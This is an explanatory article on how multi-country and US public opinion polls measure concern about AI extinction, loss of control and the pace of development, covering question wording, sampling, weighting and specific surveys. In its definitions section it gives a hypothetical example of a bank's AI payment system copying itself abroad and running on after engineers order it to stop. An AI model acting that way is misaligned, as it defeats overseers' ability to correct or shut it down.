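# How international public opinion surveys measure concern about catastrophic AI risk

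## What counts as catastrophic AI risk in a survey, and how an international poll is made

International surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) ask samples of the public in several countries the same questions. Most of the questions concern everyday benefits and harms, such as whether AI saves time at work or endangers jobs and privacy. A few surveys also ask about catastrophe, meaning human extinction, the death of a large part of humanity, or the loss of human control over AI systems. Some ask whether AI is developing too fast. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review centred on North America and Europe, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they sample and when they run the survey.

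An item, the basic unit of a survey, is one question or statement with its answer options. An item's endorsement share is the percentage of respondents who choose the answers that the pollster counts as agreement, worry or "likely". For example, the polling company YouGov (2025) reported that 43% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, adding the 16% who were "very concerned" to the 27% who were "somewhat concerned".

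### Kinds of catastrophic risk

An extinction item names human extinction, or the end of the human race, as a possible result of AI. This could happen if, for example, a terrorist group used an AI system to design a virus that killed everyone. Job loss is a different sort of harm. A translator replaced by software may suffer badly, but she can retrain, her government can support her, and society continues.

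A catastrophe short of extinction kills or ruins a large part of humanity. For example, the AI systems that run electricity grids on several continents could fail, and a tenth of the world's people could die of cold and hunger. A clinic's chatbot that leaks thousands of patients' records is also a faulty AI system, but the leak is too small to count as a catastrophe and kills no one. Specialists disagree about what "global catastrophic risk" covers. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, noted that some reserve the term for events that kill a substantial fraction of humanity without ending it. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, used it for anything from a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards to extinction.

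Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, a bank's payment system might copy itself to computers abroad and keep running after the engineers order it to stop. The engineers would have lost control even if nobody died. In a disinformation campaign, by contrast, the AI does what its user wants, such as making a fake recording of a rival for a party official. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) keeps statements about humans losing control in a separate group from questions about AI replacing workers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey question that combines outcomes. It asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so nobody can tell how much of a 20% answer is the probability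 of extinction.

A pace item is a survey question about whether AI development is too fast or should slow down, pause or stop. The answer does not by itself show which outcome, if any, the respondent is worried about. For example, a respondent might want a year's halt because she thinks companies release new systems faster than regulators can test them. She could be worried about extinction or about her son's job.

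General questions about risk reveal still less. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a question on whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to human society, with a seven-point scale that ends at "Always a risk". A respondent who dislikes fake videos can choose that answer without thinking about catastrophe. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, a US survey about technology in general, shows how large this error could be. In it, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on personal privacy, while 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race.

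### The May 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement for experts to sign. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta did not sign. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The press release also cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future, so the organisers were already presenting the statement as consistent with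 public opinion.

Within four days of the sentence's publication, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, was asking Americans whether they agreed with it. The Harvard University event survey of 2026 reused it word for word with a five-point scale, and a government survey in nine countries also reused it. Fixed wording makes it easier to compare results across places and years.

As a survey question, though, the CAIS statement is incomplete. It gives no probability, date or cost, and it does not say who should act. It also combines two claims, that AI poses a risk of extinction and that this risk should rank alongside nuclear war. A respondent who rejects either claim will disagree. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* categorized the reasons these respondents gave. Some put other problems first, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause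 extinction, and 8.8% thought AI would stay under human control. More people therefore disagree with the statement than think extinction from AI is impossible.

### The 2019 definition of a "global risk"

The second standard wording sets its threshold well below extinction. In a survey of 2,000 American adults published in January 2019, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, told respondents that a global risk is an uncertain event or condition that could cause "significant negative impact for at least 10 percent of the world's population". The centre's *General attitudes toward AI* credits this definition to the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body, and cites the foundation's report *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016).

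That report also had a much stricter test for a global catastrophe. According to ScienceAlert (2016), an event had to kill about one person in ten worldwide, or do damage on a similar scale. A recession can have a significant negative impact on a tenth of humanity while killing few people, and the Centre included a global recession among the 15 risks in its survey. It took the list from the World Economic Forum. The Forum's own definition changed from harm to several countries or industries in its *Global Risks Report 2022* (2022) to harm to a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources in its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026).

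Each American respondent was asked about five of the 15 risks, chosen at random, and estimated the chance of each occurring within ten years. Of the 573 people asked about "harmful consequences of AI", about 28% put the chance at 60% or higher. The Centre advised against taking such figures literally. The average answers implied that about eight of the 15 risks would occur within a decade, and the Centre suspected that respondents had tended to choose the middle option, a 40 to 60% chance.

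### How a multi-country poll is made

A poll starts with a sponsor, who pays for it and has a large say in its subject. The sponsor may work through another firm. For a survey on global security, the Global Challenges Foundation acted through the public relations firm Weber Shandwick, and the pollster Savanta (2018) reported online answers from 10,030 adults in countries including Brazil, China, Germany and India. Because the survey was online and limited to ages 18 to 64, it left out people without internet access and older people.

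The survey team next writes a master questionnaire, often with a blank for each country's name. They decide whether each item will be prompted, which means it names the risk, or unprompted, which means respondents must think of the risk themselves. They also choose the answer options, which affect the share of respondents who endorse an item. In the 2019 survey, 82% of Americans agreed that AI and robots require careful management, compared with an average of 88% in the European Union two years earlier. Americans were no more likely to disagree (6%, compared with 7% in the EU), and the Centre for the Governance of AI attributed the low American ranking partly to a high number of "don't know" answers.

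Translators then produce a version for each language. To check it, a second translator often translates the text back into the original language, which can show that a word such as "concerned" has become stronger or weaker in translation.

Pollsters find respondents by telephoning randomly chosen numbers, sending interviewers to people's homes, or using an online panel, which is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys on the internet. The pollster draws a quota sample from the panel, filling a set number of places for each sex, age group and so on. Some organisations instead recruit panel members by random selection, which gives them a firmer basis for statements about the whole population. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) uses a panel recruited this way. These methods reach different people, and the difference can be large where few people are online.

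Weighting corrects the mix of respondents afterwards. If young men make up 10% of the population but 5% of the sample, each young man's answer counts double. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 Americans from an opt-in panel, the weights ranged from 0.052 to 5.115, so one respondent's answers could count almost a hundred times as much as another's.

Weighting makes survey results less precise. Statisticians express this loss as a design effect, the ratio of a result's variance to the variance expected from a simple random sample of the same size. The Annenberg survey had 1,330 respondents. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error at 95% confidence for a share near 50% is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,330), or 2.7 percentage points. The survey's design effect was 1.68, and multiplying 2.7 by the square root of 1.68 gives the published margin of 3.5 points.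 This margin covers only chance variation, not any difference in outlook between people who join a panel and people who never would.

Many pollsters combine national results into a single figure called the country average, which is the mean of the national percentages with each country counted equally. Suppose 60% of people in a country of 10 million and 40% in a country of 90 million call some outcome likely. The country average is 50%, although only 42% of the combined population holds that view.

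### Five kinds of answer

Pollsters can ask people whether they agree that a risk should be a priority, how much they worry about it, how likely they think it is, how they rank it among other risks or issues, or whether they support a policy. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans all five kinds of question in two polls. It drew both samples (2,444 people in April 2023 and 2,407 in June) from the same online pool and used the same statistical method to adjust them to the US population.

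| Kind of answer | What respondents judged | Result | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a priority | The May 2023 statement | 59% agreed | June |
| Worry | Negative effects of AI, in daily life | 28% worried a fair amount or more | April |
| Likelihood | Extinction caused by AI | 9% (within 10 years) and 22% (within 50 years) thought it moderately likely or more | April |
| Rank | The single most likely cause of human extinction | 4% chose AI | April |
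| Support for a policy | A pause on certain kinds of AI research | 51% supported it | April |

Respondents commit to very little when they agree that something should be a priority, since they don't have to take money or attention away from anything else. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably agree. Some people also tend to agree with any statement an interviewer reads to them, a habit called acquiescence that is stronger in some populations than in others. Many more people may also call a risk important to manage than think it likely. In the 2019 survey, reported in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, 778 respondents read that some people worry that AI failures "could cause 10 percent or more of all humans to die". About 74% called it important to manage this problem carefully, while about 41% saw at least a 60% chance that it would affect large numbers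 of people around the world within ten years. The likelihood question did not specify a number of deaths.

Rethink Priorities pointed out that a respondent who is "concerned" about AI ending the human race may mean that the event is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. Its own question therefore asked how much people worry in daily life about negative effects of AI in general. The June poll found 59% agreement with the statement, but Rethink Priorities estimated that 68% of Americans worried only a little or not at all.

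Estimates of likelihood depend on the period the question covers and on how the answers are summarized. In a YouGov poll, 18% of Americans thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end, from any cause, within a decade, and 51% thought so for the next millennium. When Rethink Priorities asked in June for the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, the mean answer was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%.

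AI can fall in a ranking of threats because people have become more afraid of war, even if they fear AI as much as before. Results also depend on how many threats respondents can choose. In August 2025, YouGov let respondents pick up to three likely causes of extinction, and 16% included robots or AI, four times the share who had made AI their single choice in 2023 (though opinion may also have shifted in between). Ranking AI among political issues is different from ranking it among threats. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discussed a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% called extinction from AI likely and 6% placed AI among their two most important issues.

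People can support a policy for any reason, including concern about everyday harms. Most questions about a pause stem from a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* (undated) reports that the letter called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. YouGov found 58 to 61% support for a pause, depending on the framing. Rethink Priorities found 51% support after telling respondents that some technology leaders had signed the letter and briefly describing the opposing view.

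## Finding the surveys that ask about catastrophe

Most of the polls described so far covered only the United States. Multi-country surveys with questions about catastrophe are harder to find, because pollsters publish far more about jobs and how people feel about AI. A search can start with databases that collect questions from many polls, but then has to move on to news reports and the pollsters' own documents.

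### The question databases

Ready Research's online collection, *AI Public Opinion Polling*, held 1,785 questions from 50 countries in August 2025. It sorts questions with similar meanings into 37 groups. Three of these, with 3, 5 and 13 questions, concern extinction or catastrophe. One group covers superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and loss of control, and another covers support for a six-month pause in AI development. The largest group covers general feelings about AI.

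| Subject | Questions | Share of all 1,785 questions | Share of the 856 questions in groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or catastrophe | 21 | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Superintelligence and loss of control | 12 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Six-month pause | 6 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| General feelings about AI | 161 | 9.0% | 18.8% |

The two sets of shares differ because the 37 groups contain only 856 questions, fewer than half of the collection. Every group has at least three questions and covers at least two dates, so Ready Research probably leaves one-off questions ungrouped. The other 929 questions could include extinction questions that a pollster asked only once, so 1.2% is a minimum. Even so, the groups contain about four times as many questions on general feelings as on extinction, loss of control and a pause combined (161 against 39). Another five questions, all from one organisation in one country, ask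 about banning superintelligence.

The number of different questions is smaller still, because Ready Research seems to count a question once for every country where a pollster asks it. Its largest extinction group has 13 questions from 10 countries, and its loss-of-control group has 12 questions from 10 countries. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, which a British government body commissioned in 2023, had one question about extinction and one about loss of control, and ran in nine countries. If each country counts separately, that survey supplies 9 of the 13 extinction questions and 9 of the 12 loss-of-control questions. Three other groups, on international governance, trust in technology companies and familiarity with AI, show the same pattern, with 10 or 11 questions each from 10 countries.

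This is an inference, since the groups give the number of polling organisations but not their names. If it is right, two items from a single survey make up 18 of the 33 entries on extinction and loss of control, and the 33 entries contain at most 17 different questions. The same counting inflates the group on general feelings, which covers 37 countries but only three organisations. The shares in the table therefore show how much national data exists on each subject, not how often pollsters write new questions about extinction.

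The country counts can also mislead because they don't show whether one pollster worked in several countries or each country had separate polls. For example, the group on a six-month pause has six questions from two countries and three organisations, which could fit either case. Ready Research also gives each group a single agreement figure, such as 54% for concern about extinction and 28.2% for the perception of extinction risk. Neither figure is suitable to quote as a finding, because each merges several questions that different organisations asked at different times.

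The second database is the AI Survey Hub for Attitudes and Research Exchange, or AI SHARE. The Governance and Responsible AI Lab at Purdue University built it with researchers at three other American universities. In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues reported that it held about 1,800 questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023, of which 189 were public opinion surveys. The database draws on academic papers and on reports from governments, companies and think tanks. It was not yet open to the public then. Three months later, *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) described it as continuously updated and gave the same totals and years.

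AI SHARE's coverage ends in 2023, so it can include the British government's survey from that October but nothing later. Its coverage is also geographically uneven. Dreksler and colleagues call the Global South "starkly underrepresented in the AI survey corpus". If a search for Nigeria finds no question about extinction, the most likely reason is that few pollsters have asked Nigerians about AI at all.

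AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a third and narrower list, covers 45 surveys of Americans and was last updated in January 2024. It includes no multi-country surveys, but it is a useful source of search phrases because international pollsters often borrow American wording.

### Searching by the words of the question

None of these lists covers the autumn of 2026, when several pollsters asked about AI and human survival within a few weeks. Readers have to find recent surveys by searching the web, and the best search terms are phrases that pollsters reuse. The phrase "mitigating the risk of extinction", from the May 2023 statement, leads to Rethink Priorities' American poll, to a British one in Public First's *AI Safety*, and to the nine-country government survey. This phrase works better than the full sentence because the British government's summary leaves out the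 words "from AI", so an exact search that includes them could miss the nine-country survey.

Other useful search phrases are "losing control of AI", "destroy humanity", "human survival", "too fast" and "pause", each combined with "countries" or a pollster's name. A search for "attitudes to AI" will mostly turn up questions about feelings, use and work, judging by the size of Ready Research's groups.

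It helps to repeat the search in other languages, because reports on the same survey can give different details. In September 2026 the news organisation Politico commissioned Public First, a London research firm, to poll people in six countries. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report whose title means roughly "People want to slow AI development", gives the fieldwork dates, the approximate sample size in each country and the margin of error. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), an American report, gives the exact US sample size, the survey method (online) and three of the answer options.

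Such reports also let readers check the margin of error. The pollster states 2.2 percentage points, which is what the formula for a simple random sample gives for 2,000 people. That formula doesn't account for weighting, so the true margin is probably somewhat wider.

News reports can shorten a question or drop an answer option, and if the respondents didn't answer in English, the wording in a translated report has been translated twice. The next step is to find the questionnaire or data tables and read the full question and its answer options. The question qualifies if it is about extinction, loss of control or the pace of development, but not if it is only about "harm to society".

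A summary of results can't replace the questionnaire. For example, Ipsos surveyed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries online for Google in September and October 2025. The published results (Ipsos, 2026) present "some of the findings", so an item missing from them could still have been in the survey.

The fieldwork date is the one to record. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports results from 11 countries. It was published on 8 October 2026, during a public argument about whether AI could escape human control, but the interviews took place in spring 2024. Although Sacchi and Buzzelli point this out, someone who sorts search results by publication date would mistake the answers for a reaction to that argument.

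### Multi-country surveys with a qualifying item

Three surveys ask about catastrophe. The British government's survey asks about extinction and loss of control, and Politico's asks about the destruction of humanity and about a pause. YouGov's *English speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports the third, in which respondents picked the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list that included robots and AI. A dash in the table marks a detail to look up in YouGov's full results.

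| Survey | Sponsor | Fieldwork | Countries | Sample | Method | Type of item | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International survey of public opinion on AI safety | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation; pollster Deltapoll | 9–13 October 2023 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US | 10,163 (1,090 to 1,164 per country) | Online, weighted to each country's adults | Extinction; loss of control | Single round |
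| Politico six-country poll | Politico; pollster Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | Canada, France, Germany, Spain, UK, US | More than 2,000 per country | Online in the US | Extinction; pace | Single round |
| YouGov survey of Western countries | — | — | English-speaking Western countries and Western Europe | — | Online panel | Extinction, as a choice from a list of causes | Related British tracker |

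Only one of these surveys includes a question about loss of control, so any comparison of how different countries regard that risk relies on five days of interviews in October 2023, before most of the AI systems now in use existed. Only one includes a question about the pace of AI development, and no survey in the table combines all three types of question. Researchers cannot use the same respondents across countries to check whether people who fear losing control also want a pause.

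The first two surveys both include Canada, France, Germany, the UK and the US. The only countries in either survey from outside Europe and North America are Japan, Singapore and South Korea, which are also rich. Neither survey includes China, India, or any country in Africa or Latin America, which together have most of the world's people. The results therefore describe a group of wealthy countries, and anyone citing them should name those countries.

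The British government's survey and Politico's were almost three years apart and covered five of the same countries, but they can't be read as a trend because they asked different questions. One asked whether people agreed with a statement about priorities, and the other asked how large the risk was. YouGov comes closest to a repeated measurement, but only in Britain, where it had spent six years tracking what people regard as the top threats to human survival (YouGov, 2023). Dreksler, Clare and colleagues consider the lack of repeated measurements a general weakness of research on attitudes to AI, and they call on governments and research institutions to fund standardised tracking surveys.

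### Surveys that come close

Several larger surveys narrowly missed inclusion in the table. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management* reports a survey of 13,350 people in ten European countries and the United States, conducted in January and February 2023. The question was whether AI needs careful management, and people can agree that it does without having a catastrophe in mind.

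Public First ran another survey in 2026, separate from the one for Politico. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that it reached more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan, Poland and Singapore as well as emerging economies. Respondents chose their main concerns for the next five years, and one option was "AI development". This is a borderline case because the option doesn't mention the speed of development or any outcome. The survey is better evidence of where AI ranks among other worries than of concern about catastrophe.

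The multi-country surveys that appeared in autumn 2026 are mostly about the economy or people's feelings. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports a survey by the US-based Pew Research Center on jobs and economic inequality. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a survey by the polling company Gallup on positive and negative feelings about AI. Both surveys cover 37 countries, so readers could mistake them for the same one.

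Gallup designed and tested a set of AI questions for its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries, far more than any question about extinction has reached. Much of the set will concern emotions. Gallup intends to examine whether its definition of AI works in different places, how emotions about AI vary, and whether people who don't use AI can give meaningful answers.

Another candidate, a survey by the pollster Mandate, asked about harm to society, which is too general to qualify. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that it covered nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and seven other European countries. Like the British government's survey, it covered nine countries, but it had no respondents in Asia. The survey that Sacchi and Buzzelli describe does not qualify either, because its questions concern regulation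 and employment.

The questionnaires of other series are worth searching year by year, because a pollster may add an item in one round and drop it in the next. These series include the Munich Security Index, the University of Toronto's 21-country survey on AI, the polls of the Global Challenges Foundation and Gallup International (a separate organisation from the American company Gallup), and regional series such as the Eurobarometer and the Afrobarometer. A series is added to the table only if a particular item passes the test, because a questionnaire on security, for example, might list AI as one threat among many without saying what the threat is.

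### Common search errors

The most common mistake is to treat a poll of one country as a poll of the world. American polls dominate English-language news, and their wording is often suitable even though they cover only one country. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a question on the threat to human survival. An AP-NORC poll, the subject of Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), includes one on the pace of AI. Both polls sampled only Americans.

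Politico's poll shows how a list of surveys can count the same respondents twice. On 16 September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* reported only the American results, and reports covering all six countries followed a week later. A reader who lists the first story as an American poll and the later ones as an international poll will count the 2,064 Americans twice and may conclude that two surveys agree. The matching pollster and fieldwork dates show that there was only one survey.

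News reports can also overstate a poll's geographic reach. Digi24's Romanian report on the same poll is titled *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* ("Panic about artificial intelligence is spreading globally"), but the poll covered only six countries, all in Western Europe or North America.

Surveys of experts can also be mistaken for polls of the public. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* lists both on the same page. It gives the public polls their own heading, but entries of both kinds report a probability of extinction. When that number is quoted in a speech or an article, the number alone doesn't show whether it came from specialists or from a cross-section of British adults. Academic compilations also mix the two. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the LEAP Survey, which questions a panel of experts, alongside public surveys by Ipsos and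 Pew. Readers can tell the two kinds apart by the description of the sample, because a public poll recruits adults who live in a country, whereas an expert survey selects people for what they know or have published.

Headlines often claim more than the survey question measured. The word "terrified" in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) is the journalist's interpretation of responses to Politico's question about how likely AI is to destroy humanity. Of the three highest risk levels offered, Americans chose "moderate" most often, and a person can judge a risk to be moderate without being terrified. Digi24's report makes a smaller error when it states that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe want a pause. The Greek report *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (topontiki.gr, 2026) more accurately describes relative majorities,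 meaning that more people chose a pause than chose to continue. Support for a pause ranged from 45% to 51% across the six countries, and some respondents in each country chose neither side.

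## Questions about human extinction

Two of the three multi-country surveys with an extinction item covered nine countries each, and their results seem to conflict. In October 2023, between 40% and 56% of adults in each country agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. In August 2025, between 9% and 16% chose AI as one of the most likely causes of extinction. Six countries took part in both surveys, so the choice of countries can't explain a gap of that size. Opinion may have shifted in two years, but polls in the United States and Britain, where pollsters have tried many wordings, suggest that most of the gap comes from differences between the questions.

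### The nine-country survey of October 2023

The polling company Deltapoll ran the earlier survey online from 9 to 13 October for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, ahead of Britain's AI Safety Summit. Deltapoll asked respondents whether they agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement was lowest in Germany (40%) and highest in South Korea (56%). No more than 13% disagreed in any country, which is closer to one in eight than to the one in seven given in the summary of results.

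The Centre describes this as broad agreement, which is fair for South Korea. In Germany, if 40% agreed and at most 13% disagreed, at least 47% did neither, which is more than the share who agreed. The same subtraction gives at least 31% for South Korea. The summary doesn't separate neutral answers from "don't know" or give the answer scale and question order. These details matter to anyone quoting a national figure, and the data tables that accompany the summary may include them.

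The order of the questions matters because Deltapoll also asked about cyberattacks, biological weapons and humans losing control of AI. In nearly all the countries, more than half of respondents were worried about these risks. Someone who has just thought about biological weapons may find extinction easier to imagine than someone who is asked about it first.

The exact wording also needs checking, because the summary's version of the sentence lacks "from AI". If respondents saw that version, most would probably still have taken it to be about AI, since the rest of the survey was, but some could have agreed because they want governments to prevent extinction from any cause.

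Agreement with the statement didn't depend on a dislike of AI. Deltapoll also asked whether AI has more risks or more benefits, and the third column below gives the most common answer in each country.

| Country | Adults interviewed | Largest group's view of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1,114 | More risks |
| France | 1,120 | More risks |
| Germany | 1,164 | More risks |
| Italy | 1,136 | More benefits |
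| Japan | 1,137 | More risks |
| Singapore | 1,134 | More benefits |
| South Korea | 1,142 | More benefits |
| United Kingdom | 1,090 | More risks |
| United States | 1,126 | More risks |

South Koreans were the most willing to make preventing extinction a priority, and they leaned towards seeing more benefits in AI. Germans were the least willing and leaned the other way. The gap between the two countries was 16 points, more than the 4 or so that chance could produce with samples of this size. National habits in answering surveys may explain part of the gap.

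In all nine countries, more people wanted independent experts to test powerful AI than agreed that preventing human extinction should be a global priority. The lowest national figure for testing was 59%, in Japan, which is higher than South Korea's 56% for the extinction statement. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, can't explain this difference, because it would have led respondents to agree with both.

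### Agreement with a priority is not an estimate of probability

Polls that used the same sentence got similar results in Britain but differed more in the United States. In Britain, Public First found 48% agreement and 12% disagreement, close to Deltapoll's results. In the United States, Rethink Priorities found 59% agreement in June 2023, and the Benton Institute reports that 70% of voters agreed in a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute. Deltapoll's American figure was at most 56%, the top of its range.

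Disagreement varied even more. Rethink Priorities found that 26% of Americans disagreed and 12% were neutral. Four months later, Deltapoll found at most 13% disagreement in any country, so at least 31% of Americans neither agreed nor disagreed. American opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in four months, but Deltapoll may have given respondents an easier way to avoid taking a side. The samples also differed, since Rethink Priorities recruited from Prolific, an online pool of paid research participants, and kept only those who passed two attention checks. The low disagreement in Deltapoll's survey is therefore weak evidence that few people reject the statement.

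Asking about support instead of agreement had much less effect. Rethink Priorities asked the same Americans how much they agreed with the statement and how much they supported it, varying which question came first. 59% agreed and 58% supported it, while 26% disagreed and 22% opposed it. The neutral share was 12% for agreement and 18% for support. A few people who disagreed with the claim apparently didn't want to oppose the cause.

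None of these figures measures how likely people think extinction is. With about eight billion people alive, even a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, which is reason enough to want governments to act. Many Americans agreed but worried little day to day. The 59% who agreed in the June poll and the 68% who worried only a little or not at all add up to 127%, so at least 27% were in both groups.

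A 2023 British poll also found that many more people wanted action than expected disaster. YouGov reported that 64% of Britons wanted their government to develop realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up 20 points from the year before. Nearly as many (62%) wanted plans for meteorites. Only about one in ten thought a human extinction event of any kind was likely in their lifetime, unchanged from the year before. People seem to treat contingency planning as insurance against events they don't expect to happen.

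Agreeing with the statement also doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy. As Rethink Priorities pointed out, people may agree with it but reject the measures that would give AI a priority comparable to that of pandemics or nuclear weapons. Others may support some of those measures without accepting the comparison.

### Concern about the end of the human race

In the United States, the extinction question asked most often is about concern. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) reports the first result, from a poll of 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023. Asked about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, 46% in total. The large sample gave a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points before weighting, so the criticism that followed was about the question and its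 place in the poll.

Two earlier questions could have affected the answers. Respondents had just estimated how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people, and then judged a proposal to pause some AI development. The question about the pause included the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity", from the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Critics thought this wording would alarm people before they reached the question on extinction, which itself presented extinction by AI as a real possibility.

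YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the question about a pause to after the extinction items. It began by asking how likely humanity was to end, from any cause, within periods ranging from ten years to a million years. Respondents then considered AI and eight other possible causes, first estimating how likely each was to end the human race. The 10% who said it was impossible for AI to do so skipped the question about concern.

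The result was the same, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. This suggests that the wording had little effect, but the second poll changed several things at once and could have missed a difference of a few points. Removing the alarming phrase may have lowered concern while a list that included nuclear weapons and world war raised it. A proper experiment would have given different versions of the question to randomly chosen groups. YouGov did this in the same poll, but for the question about a pause.

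The table gives the later readings.

| Fieldwork | US sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | not stated | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 18 February–1 March 2026, asking about "a technology" | 2,177 | 41% |

The November 2023 figure comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a second page with the same title as April's, and the late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*. Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, too large a drop to be chance, then recovered most of the loss by June 2025. The rise is less certain. YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for the June survey. If the March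 survey had the same margin, the margin for the change between them is 4 × √2, or 5.7 points, just below the 6-point rise.

The 2026 figure doesn't belong to the same series, because YouGov asked that year whether "a technology" would end the human race. The figure could be lower than one for AI alone, even though anyone concerned about AI should logically be concerned about technology too, because people don't always answer consistently. In the second poll of April 2023, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general, before any cause had been mentioned. Later in the same interview, 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons.

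YouGov describes this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a specific event as more probable than the broader event that includes it. A specific cause is easier to picture than extinction in the abstract. The question about "a technology" may therefore have produced less concern than a question about AI asked in the same month would have.

All these polls used online panels, which could overstate concern. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If people who join online panels use AI more than other people of the same age and education, weighting by age and education won't remove that bias.

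### Whether "concerned" means "likely"

The more basic criticism is that concern about an outcome depends on both how likely and how bad people think it is. Suppose a woman gives extinction from AI a 1% chance and finds even that appalling, while her brother gives it a 20% chance but thinks nobody can do anything about it. She may answer "very concerned" and he may answer "not very concerned". Respondents also tend to guess what a pollster wants to know. Some may choose "very concerned" to show that they think human extinction would be very bad, which would raise the number of people recorded as very concerned.

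The second YouGov poll can be used to test this criticism. All nine causes in it are equally severe, because each ends in human extinction. If respondents were reporting only how bad the outcome would be, they should have been equally concerned about every cause. Instead, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons, 66% about world war, 53% about a pandemic, 52% about climate change, 37% about an asteroid and 25% about an alien invasion. Respondents must have been considering something besides severity, most likely how probable they thought each cause was.

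A comparison with the same respondents' judgements of likelihood supports this, with one large exception. The table covers the six causes for which YouGov's article gives both figures.

| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned | At least somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| An act of God | 42% | 62% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
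| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

For five of the six causes, the share of people who were concerned is within five points of the share who thought the cause likely. An act of God is the exception, since far more people thought it likely than were concerned about it. Presumably, some believers expect God to end the world and don't fear it. Concern can therefore differ from perceived likelihood, though the two shares were almost equal for AI. AI still ranked fifth of the nine causes by concern and seventh by likelihood.

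These results answer part of the criticism. Concern rises and falls with perceived likelihood, so pollsters can use it to rank threats. But it is a poor measure of how much risk people perceive. A quarter of Americans were concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, so some people will probably express concern about almost any catastrophe a pollster names.

Asking about likelihood removes the ambiguity of "concerned", but "somewhat likely" could still mean 5% to one person and 50% to another, and the April article gives no time limit for the causes in the table. Rethink Priorities (2023) ran its own poll on 14 April, partly to see whether YouGov's results would hold up with different questions. This poll set time limits, and 22% of Americans called extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, compared with the 44% in YouGov's poll a few days earlier.

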